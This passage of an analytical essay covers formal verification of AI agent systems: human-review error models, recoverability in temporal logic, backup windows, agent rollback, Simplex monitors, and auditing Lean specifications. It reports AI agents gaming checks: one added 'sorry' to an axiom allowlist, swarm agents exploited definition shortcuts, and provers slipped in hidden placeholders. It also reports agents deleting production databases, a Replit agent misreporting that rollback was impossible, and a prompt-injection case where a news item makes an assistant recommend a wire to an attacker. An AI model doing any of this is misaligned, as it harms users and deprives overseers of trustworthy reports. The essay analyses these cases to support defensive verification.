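A fair objection is that all these models rely on guesses about how people behave. Nobody knows that caseworkers catch 80 per cent of errors, and the figure may fall once they come to trust the agent. Bauer cites an experiment in which 40 clinicians diagnosed knee injuries from scans, and automation bias accounted for 45.5 per cent of the errors they made with AI assistance. That is a share of errors, not an error rate, so it cannot simply replace the 80 per cent. A made-up number may also look more reliable than it is when it appears in a machine-checked theorem.

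But leaving people out of the model is also a guess, usually that they will do whatever the design needs. And a conclusion does not always depend on the exact numbers. Suppose the agency has promised at most 10 wrong suspensions a day. If the error rate is between 3 and 8 per cent, the review time between 15 and 30 minutes and the catch rate between 60 and 90 per cent, the formula gives between 26 and 76 wrong suspensions a day, so the agency would break its promise anywhere in these ranges.

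Every version of the calculation so far has assumed that caseworkers pick files at random. With the original numbers, if their 120 files somehow included all 50 wrong flags, they would catch 40 and the promise would just hold. If their files included none, all 50 would go through. The agency should therefore find out how caseworkers choose files before it spends money on measuring the catch rate more precisely.

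Ranges help only with quantities that somebody thought to vary. A range of three to five seconds for pilots' responses in the 737 MAX would have missed a pilot who took more than ten. No plausible range of delays describes the Tupolev crew, because it was following somebody else's instructions. In such cases the modeller can drop the numbers and let people do anything, as Cleaveland and colleagues do with the other pilot. A caseworker who may do anything may approve everything, so any limit on harm has to come from the machine. For instance, a program that allows at most 120 suspensions a day provably limits wrongful suspensions to 120 a day, whatever the caseworkers do.

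Kumar and Jha propose a remedy of this kind for an invented case at a financial firm, where an AI assistant drafts emails to clients and a manager approves and sends them. An attacker hides an instruction in a news story, and the assistant drafts a recommendation to wire money to the attacker's account. The manager, who is busy and has trusted the system for four months, sends it. The approval step worked as designed, but they think the system lacked a rule that material from the news feed may inform a summary but not produce recommendations to act. Such a rule would protect the client even if the manager approved everything. They describe it as enforceable, which is optimistic, since a program would have to decide whether a sentence amounts to a recommendation, and it would sometimes be wrong. The model would therefore still need an error rate, though this one would be easier to measure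 than a busy manager's.

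## Proving that harm can be stopped or undone in time

A rule that keeps a news feed from producing payment advice will sometimes fail. The client's loss then depends on how soon someone notices and whether the bank can still recall the money. A proof about prevention covers neither, because it shows that the harm never starts while its assumptions hold, and it no longer applies once one of them fails.

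A model that leaves out recovery can overstate harm as well as understate it. In April 2026 an AI coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, a company that makes software for car rental firms. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. The hosting company, Railway, at first indicated that it could not recover the data, but then recovered it, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database* (2026). A model without recovery would have counted the deletion as a permanent loss.

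The same month, another Railway customer found the opposite after deleting the wrong storage volume through Railway's API, the interface for programs (antjanlaban, 2026, *Postgress volume lost*). Railway's documentation described a 48-hour window for undoing deletions, but an employee replied that the window covered only deletions made on the website. A model that used the documented 48 hours would have made the data seem safer than it was.

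A model built for a prevention proof is also unsuitable for proving anything about recovery. If the hazard can't occur in the model, any claim about what happens after it is vacuously true, even the claim that recovery takes one second. The modeller has to add the failure as a possible event, whatever the prevention proof concluded, and then check that the model can reach it.

### "Can recover" and "will recover"

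Temporal logic is a family of formal languages for describing how a system changes over time. Besides safety properties, Owicki and Lamport (1982) describe liveness properties, which require that something good eventually happens. Describing recovery also involves saying which futures are open to the system. One branch of temporal logic does this by combining A ("in every possible future") or E ("in at least one possible future") with G ("at every moment") or F ("at some moment").

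| Formula | In words |
|---|---|
| AG *p* | *p* holds in every state the system can reach |
| EF *p* | At least one future leads to *p* |
| AF *p* | Every future leads to *p* |
| AG EF recovered | Wherever the system ends up, a path to recovery exists |
| AG(hazard → AF≤T recovered) | Whenever the hazard occurs, recovery follows within time T in every future |

The last two formulas are easy to confuse in ordinary language, since "the system can always recover" could mean either. A graph with three states separates them. Each line lists the states that can come next, one hour later:

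```
correct    ->  correct, corrupted
corrupted  ->  corrupted, restoring
restoring  ->  correct
```

Let `recovered` be true when the records are correct, and let the hazard be the state `corrupted`. AG EF recovered holds because every state has a path to `correct`. But the system can stay in `corrupted` indefinitely if nobody starts the restoration, so AG(hazard → AF≤T recovered) fails for every T.

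Leslie Lamport, who devised the specification language TLA+, thinks nobody should want mere possibility as a requirement. *Proving Possibility Properties*, a note by Lamport, gives the example of a customer being able to withdraw money from a cash machine. That is too weak, because even someone without an account could get money out if a meteorite hit the machine. The real requirement is that a customer who presses the right buttons receives the money. Lamport does accept possibility proofs as a check on the model, because a model in which nobody can press the buttons is wrong.

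The objection is right about promises to users, but AG EF recovered is still worth checking because it fails if the system can reach a state from which it cannot recover. Some popular tools make the check awkward. *Reactive Synthesis* (2018) gives "there is always a way to reach the 'reset' state" as a property that linear temporal logic, which describes one run at a time, cannot express. Computer Things' *Proving What's Possible* (2026) notes that TLA+ and Alloy do not support such claims directly. Users can instead ask the tool to prove that a state never occurs. A counterexample shows that the state is reachable from some starting point, but not that it stays reachable after everything that might go wrong.

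### A backup that expires after 24 hours

Suppose a company's AI agent updates customer records. The software copies each record just before the agent changes it and deletes the copy 24 hours later. One morning the agent corrupts several thousand records. A routine check detects the damage after 6 hours, a manager takes 2 hours to decide on a restoration, and the restoration takes 10, so it finishes before the copies are deleted. If the agent corrupts the records at 10 am on a Saturday, the check still finds the damage at 4 pm, but the manager doesn't see the alert until 8 am on Monday, after the software has deleted the copies.

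| Stage | Weekday (hours) | Weekend (hours) |
|---|---|---|
| Detection | 6 | 6 |
| Waiting for the manager | 0 | 40 |
| Decision | 2 | 2 |
| Restoration | 10 | 10 |
| Total | 18 | 58 |
| Recovery window | 24 | 24 |
| Result | Recovered, 6 hours to spare | Data lost |

The *recovery window* is the time between the start of a harmful event and the point after which the damage cannot be undone. Here it closes on Sunday at 10 am, 22 hours before the manager reads the alert. The three-state graph does not represent that point. To include it, the modeller must add a fourth state, `lost`, with no arrow back to `correct`, and then `AG EF recovered` fails too.

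Following Lamport's advice, the software's maker could prove that if someone orders a restoration while the copies have at least 10 hours left, the records will be correct within 10 hours. This proof needs no assumption about managers. The company then has to show that someone always gives the order within 14 hours of the error. On the weekday the order comes after 8 hours, but at the weekend it comes after 48, which is too late.

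Faster detection or restoration would not have met the 24-hour deadline on Saturday. With instant detection the total would still be 58 hours, because the manager would not see the alert until Monday morning, and with instant restoration it would be 48. Keeping the copies for 72 hours would be enough for an ordinary weekend, but a public holiday on Monday would bring the total to 82. A better fix is for the software to suspend the expiry as soon as the check finds damage. Then only detection has to meet the 24-hour deadline, provided that the agent cannot delete the copies first.

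The recovery window is also often shorter than the advertised retention period. If the company instead made one backup each midnight and kept it for 24 hours, an error at 10 am would leave 14 hours before the last good backup was deleted, and even the weekday recovery would fail. The window can also depend on a contract. According to Replit's *Data recovery*, customers on one of its plans get seven days of history for production databases, so a proof that assumes seven days depends on the customer's subscription.

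If the window for recovery varies, the specification can require the system to reach `recovered` without passing through `lost`, instead of setting a fixed time limit. Engineers call this a reach-avoid property. Ammann's *Safeguarded AI* lists certificates for such properties among the forms of evidence that ARIA's formal-verification programme aims to support.

### What counts as recovered

Restoring Saturday's copies would also erase any legitimate changes staff had since made to the same records. Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, tested this with files that an agent had edited and a colleague had then edited again. Restoring the whole original file erased the colleague's work every time. A merge that compared the versions kept the colleague's work when the two edits were in separate paragraphs, and left the decision to a person when the edits were on the same line. In a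 database test, the undo step restored the original state exactly, but it did so by deleting a table the agent had created, along with a row somebody had since added to it.

A specification that defines `recovered` as "the data are as they were before the error" would accept a recovery that also erased changes other people made after the error. It should require that the agent's changes are gone and that everyone else's are still there.

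Recovery also has to last. If the faulty agent is still running, it may corrupt the restored records an hour later, and AF≤T recovered would still be satisfied. *An STL-based Formulation of Resilience in Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022) requires a system to return to acceptable behaviour within a time α and then maintain it for at least a time β. A follow-up, *An STL-based Approach to Resilient Control for Cyber-Physical Systems* (2022), measures the margin by which a system meets or misses each requirement. With α at 24 hours, the weekday recovery has a margin of 6 hours, and the weekend one would have had a margin of −34 hours even if the copies had survived. Its measure ranks a system that narrowly meets both limits above one that recovers too late but then stays recovered for longer.

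### Rollback for AI agents

*Revisable by Design* (2026) separates undoing an agent's mistake into restoring its context, the text it works from, and reversing its changes to the world. The context is data and can always be cut back to an earlier point, but changes to the world can be reversed only in part. *Rollback the World, Keep the Reflection* (2026) also stresses that cutting back the context does not repair the world.

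The system in *AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) saves an agent's context and workspace files together, and lets the agent return to any saved point with a note on what went wrong. On 82 long engineering tasks, GPT-5.4 succeeded 87.8 per cent of the time with this system and 62.2 per cent when it could only carry on from its mistakes. When the team rewound the context but not the files, success fell to 43.9 per cent, which was worse than with no rollback, presumably because the agent no longer had a record of the changes it had made.

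Zhuang and colleagues also took 50 runs that had got stuck and restarted each one with and without rewinding. With rewinding, 30 per cent of them recovered, compared with 8 per cent without it. Every task had a known solution from its starting state, so most of the other 70 per cent could probably still have been finished, but the agent did not find a way. This result illustrates the difference between AG EF and AF, although the experiment measured unfinished work, not harm.

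AgentRewind restores only files in the workspace, so it cannot undo a network request or a call to an outside service. The survey *Always-On Agents* (2026) found some form of rollback in only 27 of 435 works, and even fewer covered reversing effects on the outside world.

To find out how many tools have such effects, Waghmare and Sufi graded 536 tools that AI agents can call through a common protocol, MCP:

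| Class | Meaning | Tools |
|---|---|---|
| R0 | Changes nothing | 333 |
| R1 | The earlier state can be restored exactly | 31 |
| R2 | A further action makes up for the change at a known, limited cost | 18 |
| R3 | Recovery needs a person, an outside process or unlimited effort | 39 |
| R4 | Irreversible | 115 |

More than half of the 203 tools that change something are therefore in the irreversible class. These grades are drafts made with AI assistance. One of the two authors reviewed a sample, also with AI help, and agreed with only 75 of 148 ratings. In 67 of the other 73 cases, the reviewer's rating was more severe. The exact count is therefore unreliable, but the review gives no reason to think that the grades exaggerate the problem.

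Class R1 requires that someone recorded the earlier state in full, that the agent or its user has the authority to write it back, and that no outsider has seen the changed state or acted on it. An undo command can exist even when one of these conditions fails, so Waghmare and Sufi do not accept the command alone as a reason to let an agent act unsupervised. In their tests, a documented undo for Git, a program that tracks versions of code, worked for ordinary changes but lost information when the agent had been in the middle of combining two versions.

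An agent's own report of what it can undo is poor evidence. A Replit coding agent deleted a production database and told its user, Jason Lemkin, that rollback would not work, but Lemkin then recovered the data by hand (Fortune, 2025). *Evidence-Governed Adoption of Self-Generated Updates in Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) recommends testing the rollback procedure and identifying, before the agent starts work, which effects it cannot reverse. For the company with the corrupted records, this would mean doing a practice restoration.

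### Backup controllers and the faults they share

The Simplex architecture intervenes just before damage happens, rather than repairing it afterward as a restoration does. It combines a capable controller that nobody can fully verify, a simple controller that engineers have verified, and a monitor that switches from the first to the second when the system approaches danger. *Integrate Mixed-Criticality Components with Formalized Architectural Patterns* (Sha, 2008) explains the idea with sorting. A fast but unverified program sorts a list, a verified check confirms that the result is in order, and a slow verified program sorts the list if the fast one fails or takes too long. The output is always correct, even if a person does the first sort instead of a program.

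For a physical system, the monitor checks whether the simple controller could still keep the system safe after the next command. The Boeing 777 has a modern flight controller and a secondary one based on the control laws of the older 747. According to Sha, the modern controller should keep the aircraft within the range of conditions that the secondary one can handle.

A monitor that switches to a backup controller must also act within a recovery window, usually measured in seconds. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second and its backup controller brakes at 5 m/s². Stopping takes 20² / (2 × 5) = 40 metres. If the monitor needs half a second to notice an obstacle and switch, the car covers another 10 metres, so the obstacle must be at least 50 metres away when the monitor can first detect it. If a wet road halves the braking, the car needs 90 metres. A monitor designed for 50 metres then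 switches too late, even though every component works as its proof requires.

Sha lists three things to verify: faults in the complex component cannot corrupt the simple one, the simple one runs in time, and it works despite every fault in the stated model. The first is especially hard to ensure when the complex component is an AI agent with broad access. The agent at PocketOS found a stored access token for the company's whole Railway account, and with a single call it deleted the database and, according to PocketOS's founder, the volume's backups. Writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, Abdelwahab says that the call made the backups look unavailable and that Railway keeps separate copies off-site for disasters. On either account, one call affected both the data and the customer's means of restoring it.

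The monitor also needs to detect the danger. In *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026) propose Simplex for vehicles and robots that use large AI models. They note that if the perception software leaves a pedestrian out of its description of the scene, even correct reasoning from that description can lead to false conclusions about the street. A monitor that relies on the same description will also miss the pedestrian and will not switch to the backup controller.

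*The Black-Box Simplex Architecture for Runtime Assurance of Autonomous CPS* (2021) drops the requirement for a verified backup controller. Instead, the switching software checks each proposed sequence of backup commands as the system runs and stores the last one that passed. The safety guarantee then depends on these checks, which still have to predict how the vehicle and its surroundings will behave.

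A backup also gives little protection against a fault it shares with the main system. On the first flight of the Ariane 5 rocket in 1996, the software in the backup guidance unit failed when a value related to horizontal speed exceeded a limit. About 0.05 seconds later the active unit, which had identical hardware and software, failed for the same reason, according to extracts from the inquiry published by Universität Bielefeld. The rocket veered off course and broke up. In 2024 Google Cloud deleted the systems of the Australian pension fund UniSuper, including the copies in a second region. The Pragmatic Engineer's *Google Cloud deletes Australian trading fund's infra* credits the fund for keeping backups elsewhere.

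Shared causes also mean that multiplying the failure rates of prevention and recovery underestimates how often both fail. Suppose prevention fails in 1 per cent of cases and recovery in 10 per cent. If the failures are independent, both happen in 0.1 per cent of cases. But if a fifth of prevention failures have a cause that also disables recovery, both happen in 0.01 × (0.2 + 0.8 × 0.1) = 0.28 per cent of cases, almost three times as many. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) makes a similar point about society. It models prevention and recovery separately but warns that the same institutions may support both.

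*Synergistic Simplex* (2026) recommends using different algorithms or sensors for backups, because a copy of a learned component has the same design faults. By that reasoning, a second copy of a language model is a poor backup for the first.

Finally, the fallback mode has to be safe for the whole system. FAA (2015) warned that a Boeing 787 powered continuously for 248 days could lose all its alternating-current power, because a counter would overflow and put all the generator control units into failsafe mode at once. Shutting down may protect one generator, but an aircraft in flight needs at least some of its generators running. After the Ariane failure, the inquiry recommended that no sensor should stop sending its best available data (ESA, *The Inquiry Board's Recommendations*). Similarly, switching off an AI agent that pays benefits prevents wrong decisions but also stops the payments.

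### Harms with no way back

Let `leaked` mean that outsiders have read a patient's medical file. No later action makes them forget it, so an accurate model has no path from `leaked` to `recovered`. The formula AG(leaked → AF≤T recovered) can hold only if the system never reaches `leaked`, which makes it equivalent to AG ¬leaked, a ban on leaks. The specification should state the ban directly. People are tempted to satisfy a recovery formula by redefining `recovered` as "the file is offline again", which may be achievable but does not restore the patient's privacy. Treating compensation as recovery from a death has the same problem.

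A ban on leaks has to cover actions that look harmless. Once an agent has read private data, even a request for a web page can leak some of it. Waghmare and Sufi replayed recorded agent runs with a guard that treats such requests as irreversible. In 29 of the runs, an attack had succeeded and they could identify the action responsible. The guard would have asked for approval before all 29 actions, while a simpler rule that asks only before actions that change something would have caught 18. Across 1,209 harmless runs, the guard would have asked for approval 1,904 times, only nine more than the simpler rule. But that is still more than one and a half times per run, and a busy person may approve a leak without reading the request.

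A machine's design can enforce some bans. Sha's example is a pump that lets patients give themselves morphine after surgery by pressing a button. Nobody can verify the patient's behavior, so the pump has to be safe whatever the patient does. A hard limit on the dose achieves this if the limit is right for that patient. Where no design can rule out death, the specification can only put an upper limit on its probability.

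Many irreversible harms also follow a reversible stage. Too much morphine slows a patient's breathing before it kills, so a hospital can require both a dose limit and a nurse's response within a few minutes of an alarm. Designers can sometimes create such a stage by adding a delay. Railway now delays every deletion by 48 hours, including those made through the API, and an email system can hold outgoing messages for ten minutes so the sender can cancel them. A delay helps only if somebody notices the mistake before the delay ends. If a check takes six hours to find an error, as in the example of the corrupted records, a ten-minute hold would be too short.

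## Testing the specification before trusting the proof

"The system can recover" and "the system will recover" differ by one letter in a formula, and a proof checker will accept a proof of either, so someone has to check whether the team wrote the one it meant. Careful reading helps, but engineers can also test specifications, as they do programs, usually in far less time than a proof takes.

Suppose a clinic gives every patient on its waiting list an urgency score, where 1 is the most urgent. An AI model writes a function that sorts the scores, a specification for it and a machine-checked proof. The specification has a single postcondition, that the output is in order:

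for every position *i*, if *i* + 1 < length(out), then out[*i*] ≤ out[*i* + 1]

*IronSpec* (Goldweber, Yu and colleagues) uses this postcondition as an example of a mistake that many newcomers to verification make. A function that ignores its input and returns an empty list satisfies it, because an empty list has no neighbours in the wrong order. The clinic's program could therefore discard the whole waiting list and still have a valid proof. Such a specification is *underspecified*, meaning that it also accepts behaviour its writers would reject.

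The checks below start with the quickest. If a check leads the team to change the statement, the team has to repeat the earlier checks.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Freeze the statement and compare it with the one proved | A proof of an easier theorem | A statement that was already wrong |
| List the axioms | Placeholders and extra axioms | Faulty definitions, and assumptions inside the theorem |
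| Look for vacuity | Assumptions that can never hold | Assumptions that could hold but are false in practice |
| Try chosen examples | Wrong verdicts on known cases | Cases nobody thought of |
| Generate cases at random | Wrong verdicts on unplanned cases | Rare cases, and errors that the tests share |
| Change the specification or the code and rerun the proof | Behaviour that the specification leaves open | Mistakes that the code and the specification share |

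### Placeholders and axioms

Lean lets people write `sorry` in place of any missing part of a proof. The file still compiles, with a warning, and Lean fills the gap with an axiom called `sorryAx`, which can prove anything. The Lean Language Reference's *Validating a Lean Proof* explains that the tick marks beside a theorem in the editor do not reveal a `sorry` in an earlier result that the theorem uses. The command `#print axioms` does, because it lists every axiom on which the theorem depends, directly or indirectly. An ordinary proof should show no axioms other than `propext`, `Classical.choice` and `Quot.sound`, which are standard in Lean's logic.

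Searching a proof's text for the word `sorry` can miss placeholders. Vamshi and Yang (2026), in *Reward-Oracle MCTS for Formal Theorem Proving*, ran `#print axioms` on every proof that compiled in their tests of three AI provers. DeepSeek-Prover-V2-7B had apparently solved 44 of 659 university competition problems, but 19 of the 44 proofs depended on `sorryAx`. Those 19 had passed the compiler and a scan for the word because a search command, `apply?`, can insert the placeholder without the word appearing in the text. The audit removed no proofs by the other two models, and none by DeepSeek's model on three other problem sets.

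The AI model should not be able to edit this check, including the list of expected axioms and the script that reads it. *Long-horizon autoformalization of a core theorem underlying MIP* = RE* (2026) describes a project in which AI agents translated a result from quantum complexity theory into Lean. The build stopped whenever a monitored theorem depended on an axiom that was not on the list. During an automated repair, an agent added `sorry` to the list so that a failing check would pass. An audit detected the change 14 minutes later, and the project restored the list and proved the missing lemma. This was the only recorded case of its kind in the project.

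An axiom list does not include assumptions stated in the theorem itself. The same project had turned an unproved premise into a hypothesis, so the theorem in effect began "if this premise holds". That is honest, but only people who read the theorem statement will notice the assumption.

Definitions do not appear in the list either. If the AI model defines "in order" as a property that every list has, it needs no extra axiom to prove that its output is in order. *AI Agent Swarms as Researchers* (Gusev and Bernal Neira, 2026) reports that in one swarm of research agents, 34 of 71 Lean tasks passed by using a shortcut in a definition instead of a real proof.

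In large projects, the problem can go unnoticed for some time. In *CompCert4Lean* (2026), coding agents translated a verified C compiler from Rocq to Lean. The first audit of the whole project found 1,091 propositions that had become `True`, which takes one step to prove. It also found that a build of the "whole project" had compiled only a root file, because that file imported none of the translated modules. The number of proved theorems does not reliably show progress either. *ProofVMM* (2026) describes a submission with 21 kernel-checked theorems, none of which was a step towards its target.

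### Comparing the proof with a trusted statement

A Lean tool called comparator catches changes to the theorem and its definitions. The team writes a "challenge" file containing the definitions and the theorem statement but no proof, and the AI model submits a "solution" file. Comparator then

1. builds the solution in a sandbox, so that malicious code in it cannot interfere with the check,
2. confirms that the theorem and every definition its statement uses are the same in both files,
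3. confirms that the proof uses only axioms from a permitted list, and
4. runs the proof through Lean's kernel again.

According to the tool's page on Reservoir, Lean's package index, a solution that passes proves the challenge statement with no other axioms. If the clinic's challenge file defines "in order" properly, a solution with a looser definition fails at step 2.

The Lean Language Reference recommends the comparator tool for high-risk cases such as prize competitions, and it counts unreviewed AI-generated proofs as possibly malicious. *AXLE* (2026) presents a faster tool that compares statements and axioms but does not recheck everything in Lean's memory, so it does not protect against code that installs unchecked theorems there. The paper describes this as rarely an issue with AI-generated proofs. That may well be true, but a safety claim about an AI system justifies the slower check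 with comparator.

Neither tool can detect a mistake in the challenge file. If the clinic's file contains only the "in order" postcondition, a function that always returns `[]` passes all four steps. In a discussion in the Lean community's Zulip Chat Archive, one participant warned that it is easy to make the mistake of generating these files automatically from an untrusted source such as an AI. The remaining checks are meant to find mistakes in the challenge file.

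### Assumptions that nothing satisfies

Suppose the specification also has a precondition with three parts: the list has more than 100 scores, each score is a whole number from 1 to 100, and no score appears twice. Each part is plausible for a busy clinic, but no list satisfies all three. Any function then meets the specification, and its proof is vacuous.

The simplest check is to produce one typical input that satisfies the precondition. A trivial input isn't enough, because it can satisfy a precondition that no other input does. For example, the precondition "every score is lower than every other score" holds for a list with one patient, but not for any list that needs sorting.

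Errors like this get into published work and financial software. In *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking*, Ammanamanchi, Bhat and Biderman (2026) audited five widely used collections of Lean problems. Their automatic checkers raised 4,833 findings and mechanically certified 398 of them, including vacuous theorems and unsound axioms. Gusev and Bernal Neira mention a kinetic theory theorem about a class of functions that turned out to contain only the zero function. Lean had accepted the proof, and a human reviewer noticed the problem. Goldweber and colleagues cite a verified smart contract from Notional Finance that had a double-spending vulnerability, discovered in 2022, because part of its specification was vacuous.

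Some empty cases are easy to overlook in Lean because its functions always return a value, even where mathematicians would call the result undefined. *ProofVMM* lists these default values among the failures it found in an audit. Suppose the clinic specifies that the average wait, total minutes divided by number of patients, is at most 30. If the clinic turns everyone away, the average is 0/0, and it meets the target because Lean evaluates division by zero as 0.

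### Cases to accept and cases to reject

The "in order" postcondition is not vacuous, so it passes the previous check. A simple program can still find the fault, because the postcondition mentions the output but not the input. Goldweber and colleagues' sanity checker checks for this fault. It gives its most severe warning if no postcondition depends on any input or none constrains the output, and a milder one if they constrain only part of the output. The checker needs neither a proof nor a finished function, so the clinic could run it on the first day.

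Examples then show what is wrong and whether a repair works. Take the input `[2, 1, 1]`. The right output, `[1, 1, 2]`, satisfies the faulty specification, so a test suite made up only of right answers would not expose it. The suite also needs wrong answers that the specification must reject:

| Postcondition | `[1, 1, 2]` (right) | `[]` | `[0, 0, 0]` | `[1, 2, 2]` |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In order | accepts | accepts | accepts | accepts |
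| In order, same length as the input | accepts | rejects | accepts | accepts |
| In order, same length, same set of values | accepts | rejects | rejects | accepts |
| In order, permutation of the input | accepts | rejects | rejects | rejects |
| Strictly increasing, permutation of the input | rejects | rejects | rejects | rejects |

Someone who had seen only the problem with `[]` might stop at the second row. The fourth row is the proper repair, because a permutation contains each value exactly as often as the input does, so the function cannot drop, invent or duplicate a score. The last row is too strict, since no function could sort this list and satisfy it. A specification that is too strict is less dangerous than a loose one because the proof fails, but the team may spend days looking for a bug in correct code.

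Many specifications cannot be run on an example because they contain phrases such as "for every number". Goldweber and colleagues instead write small proofs that the specification accepts or rejects a particular case. For the input `[42, 1, 500]`, they try to prove that the faulty specification rejects the output `[42, 500]`. The attempt fails, which could mean either that the specification is wrong or that the prover needs more help. They then prove that the specification accepts `[42, 500]`, which shows that the specification is wrong. They wrote 70 of these proofs for variants of five small specifications, and only 21 needed extra help, averaging 1.7 lines.

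Preconditions need the same treatment. Agarwal, Neamtu and colleagues (2026), in *Verus-SpecGym*, illustrate the four kinds of test with a function that finds the first position of a number in a sorted list, counting from 0, and returns −1 if the number is absent:

| Test | Case | Faulty specification that it exposes |
|---|---|---|
| Accept a valid input | `[10, 20, 20, 20, 30]` | Requires each number to be larger than the one before |
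| Reject an invalid input | `[3, 2, 3]` | Checks only the length of the list |
| Accept a right answer | −1 when searching the first list for 24 | Allows only positions within the list |
| Reject a wrong answer | 3 when searching the first list for 20 | Allows any position that contains 20 |

### Ten errors in six verified systems

Goldweber and colleagues tried their methods on eight small example specifications with known faults and six specifications from real verified systems. They found ten errors in the six real specifications, and the systems' developers confirmed all ten. The sanity checker gave the first hint of five errors, small proofs about particular cases gave the first hint of three, and mutation, described below, gave the first hint of two.

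Two of the errors were in a verified encryption library from Amazon Web Services. The specification of its `Encrypt` function constrained only part of the output, so a function that always returned a single zero byte would have satisfied it. The library's code appeared to be correct, but a later update could have broken it without causing the proof to fail.

The errors in QBFT, a protocol that lets a group of computers agree on the next block of a blockchain, are more worrying because they concern the world model. The proof has to hold even if some of the computers are dishonest, so the model includes an adversary. This adversary could copy signatures only from certain types of message, although a real one could copy them from any message it received. When Goldweber and colleagues removed this restriction, the safety proof failed, and they constructed a run that violated the safety property.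 A second error made the run possible by letting the adversary use honest computers' signatures that it had never received. The original proof had passed because these two errors and a related third one cancelled each other out.

The safety property was fine, so checking it alone could not have revealed this. The team considered what a dishonest computer ought to be able to do and tested whether the model allowed it. The same approach would suit a model of an AI agent or a caseworker. Anyone relying on a proof that no action by the agent can cause a loss should first list some actions that the real agent can take and confirm that the model permits them.

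### Random cases

People tend to choose examples that they already understand. Property-based testing reduces this bias by generating cases at random and looking for one that breaks a stated property. Feng, Kurin and colleagues (2026), in *Certified Program Synthesis with a Multi-Modal Verifier*, use it to test specifications before anyone writes the code. For each input with a known right answer, they check that

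1. the precondition accepts the input,
2. the postcondition accepts the right answer, and
3. the postcondition accepts no other answer.

Only the last check would catch the clinic's mistake, and purely random outputs would be a poor way to run it. Ten different numbers in random order have only a 1 in 3,628,800 chance of being sorted, so the faulty "in order" test would correctly reject almost every random output, and its fault would stay hidden. Feng and colleagues therefore also make small changes to the right answer, such as deleting an element or adding a little to a number. Deleting the last element of `[1, 1, 2]` gives `[1, 1]`, which is in order, so the faulty specification accepts it and the check reports an error.

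The team applied this to VERINA and CLEVER, two benchmarks for AI-written verified code that have human-written specifications. Random testing found 31 problems in one day on a laptop, and comparison with other specifications using an AI prover raised the total to 34, about 10 per cent of the 350 entries. In 28 entries, or 8 per cent, the postcondition was underspecified. Testing was also faster, taking 9 minutes to find the 13 problems it detected in VERINA, while the comparison with the AI prover took about 8 hours.

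The third check assumes there is only one right answer. If two patients have the same urgency score and the output lists patients instead of scores, either could come first, and the check would report an error in a correct specification. The tests can also share a mistake with the specification. Feng and colleagues' system generated three specifications that were wrong because they were too strict in unusual cases. None of its test inputs included those cases, so the tests passed.

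A failed test needs investigating before anyone blames the specification. *Beyond Type-checking* (2026) re-examined 469 AI-written specifications that had not passed their tests. In 357 cases, the testing software itself had produced an error, and in the other 112 there was too little evidence to confirm a fault in the specification.

### Changing the specification or the code

Once a proof exists, it can help test the specification. Goldweber and colleagues make a small change to the specification, called a mutation, and rerun the proof without changing the code. If the proof still passes with a stricter specification, the original allowed behaviour that the code never shows, and someone should ask whether that behaviour would be acceptable.

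For the clinic, one mutation replaces ≤ with <, so the output must be strictly increasing. If the code always returns `[]`, the proof still passes, which strongly suggests that something is wrong. If the code really sorts, the proof fails because a sorted list can contain the same score twice, so the mutation gives no hint that the permutation condition is missing. Mutations alter conditions already in the specification, so they are a poor way to discover a missing one. In Goldweber and colleagues' own experiment with a faulty sorting specification and a correct sorting function, no mutation gave a warning.

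Their tool discards mutations that loosen the specification or leave its meaning unchanged, since the proof would pass anyway, and those that make the specification vacuous. Across all the specifications, 61 mutations survived, and 13 of these were false alarms because the developers had intended the looseness. One of the useful ones showed that a server could satisfy the specification of daisy-nfsd, a verified file server, while answering certain requests with only errors. Testing a small specification took seconds, while testing the largest took about three hours on a cluster of 21 machines.

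The team can also change the code without changing the specification. Replacing the clinic's sorting function with one that returns `[]` and rerunning the proof would have exposed the fault immediately. Fonseca and colleagues similarly removed IronFleet's duplicate filter and found that the program still passed verification. The test is conclusive only when the proof passes. When it fails, the new code may violate the specification, or the old proof steps may not fit the new code. Goldweber and colleagues mutate only specifications, partly because they are shorter and because a program can often determine whether one specification is stricter than another.

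### Eighty flawed specifications in CLEVER

*CLEVER* (2025) is a benchmark of 161 short programming problems, each with a reference specification in Lean. Feng and colleagues had reported problems with 18 of its entries. *Isomorphism Is Not Enough* (Sosso, Arora and Spitters, 2026) audited the benchmark more thoroughly and found arguably erroneous specifications in 80 entries, almost half. The benchmark's authors reviewed and accepted every finding.

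Sosso and colleagues had three AI agents write their own specification from each problem's description and then try to prove it equivalent to the reference specification. When no proof was possible, the agents had to argue which of the two was wrong, giving reasons or a counterexample. This is slower than random testing, but it compares the whole specifications instead of checking them on a few cases.

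Of the 80 flawed references, 48 contained recurring mistakes in the use of Lean's notation. The most common was "and" where the author needed "if … then". In the clinic's postcondition, this mistake would give

for every position *i*, *i* + 1 < length(out) and out[*i*] ≤ out[*i* + 1]

Since *i* ranges over all whole numbers from 0 up, the formula now requires the list to be longer than every number, so no list satisfies it. The two versions look almost the same, but testing the formula on a single correct answer, `[1, 1, 2]`, would expose the mistake.

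The agents also wrote programs and tried to prove them correct against the reference specifications. This exposed only about half of the flawed specifications. For most of the others, the agents proved a program correct despite the flaw. A successful proof is therefore weak evidence that the specification is right, and it is weakest when the specification is too loose, since loose specifications are easier to satisfy.

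A comparison of two specifications can also be vacuous. CLEVER counts two specifications as equivalent if every program that satisfies one also satisfies the other. If no program can satisfy either, they count as equivalent whatever they are about, and Sosso and colleagues found two such cases. They suggest also requiring a program that provably meets each specification. In another 13 entries, the reference specification was sound, but none of the agents' specifications matched it because the description had more than one reasonable reading. Choosing the right reading is part of translating the description into a formula, and comparing formulas cannot settle it.

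### Specifications written and judged by AI

Agarwal and colleagues measured how well AI models write specifications. They asked models to write Verus specifications of the valid inputs and correct outputs for 581 problems from the programming competition site Codeforces. Verus is a verifier for the Rust language. They converted the specifications into programs that could accept or reject particular cases. The tests included "hacks", inputs that competitors had devised to break each other's solutions.

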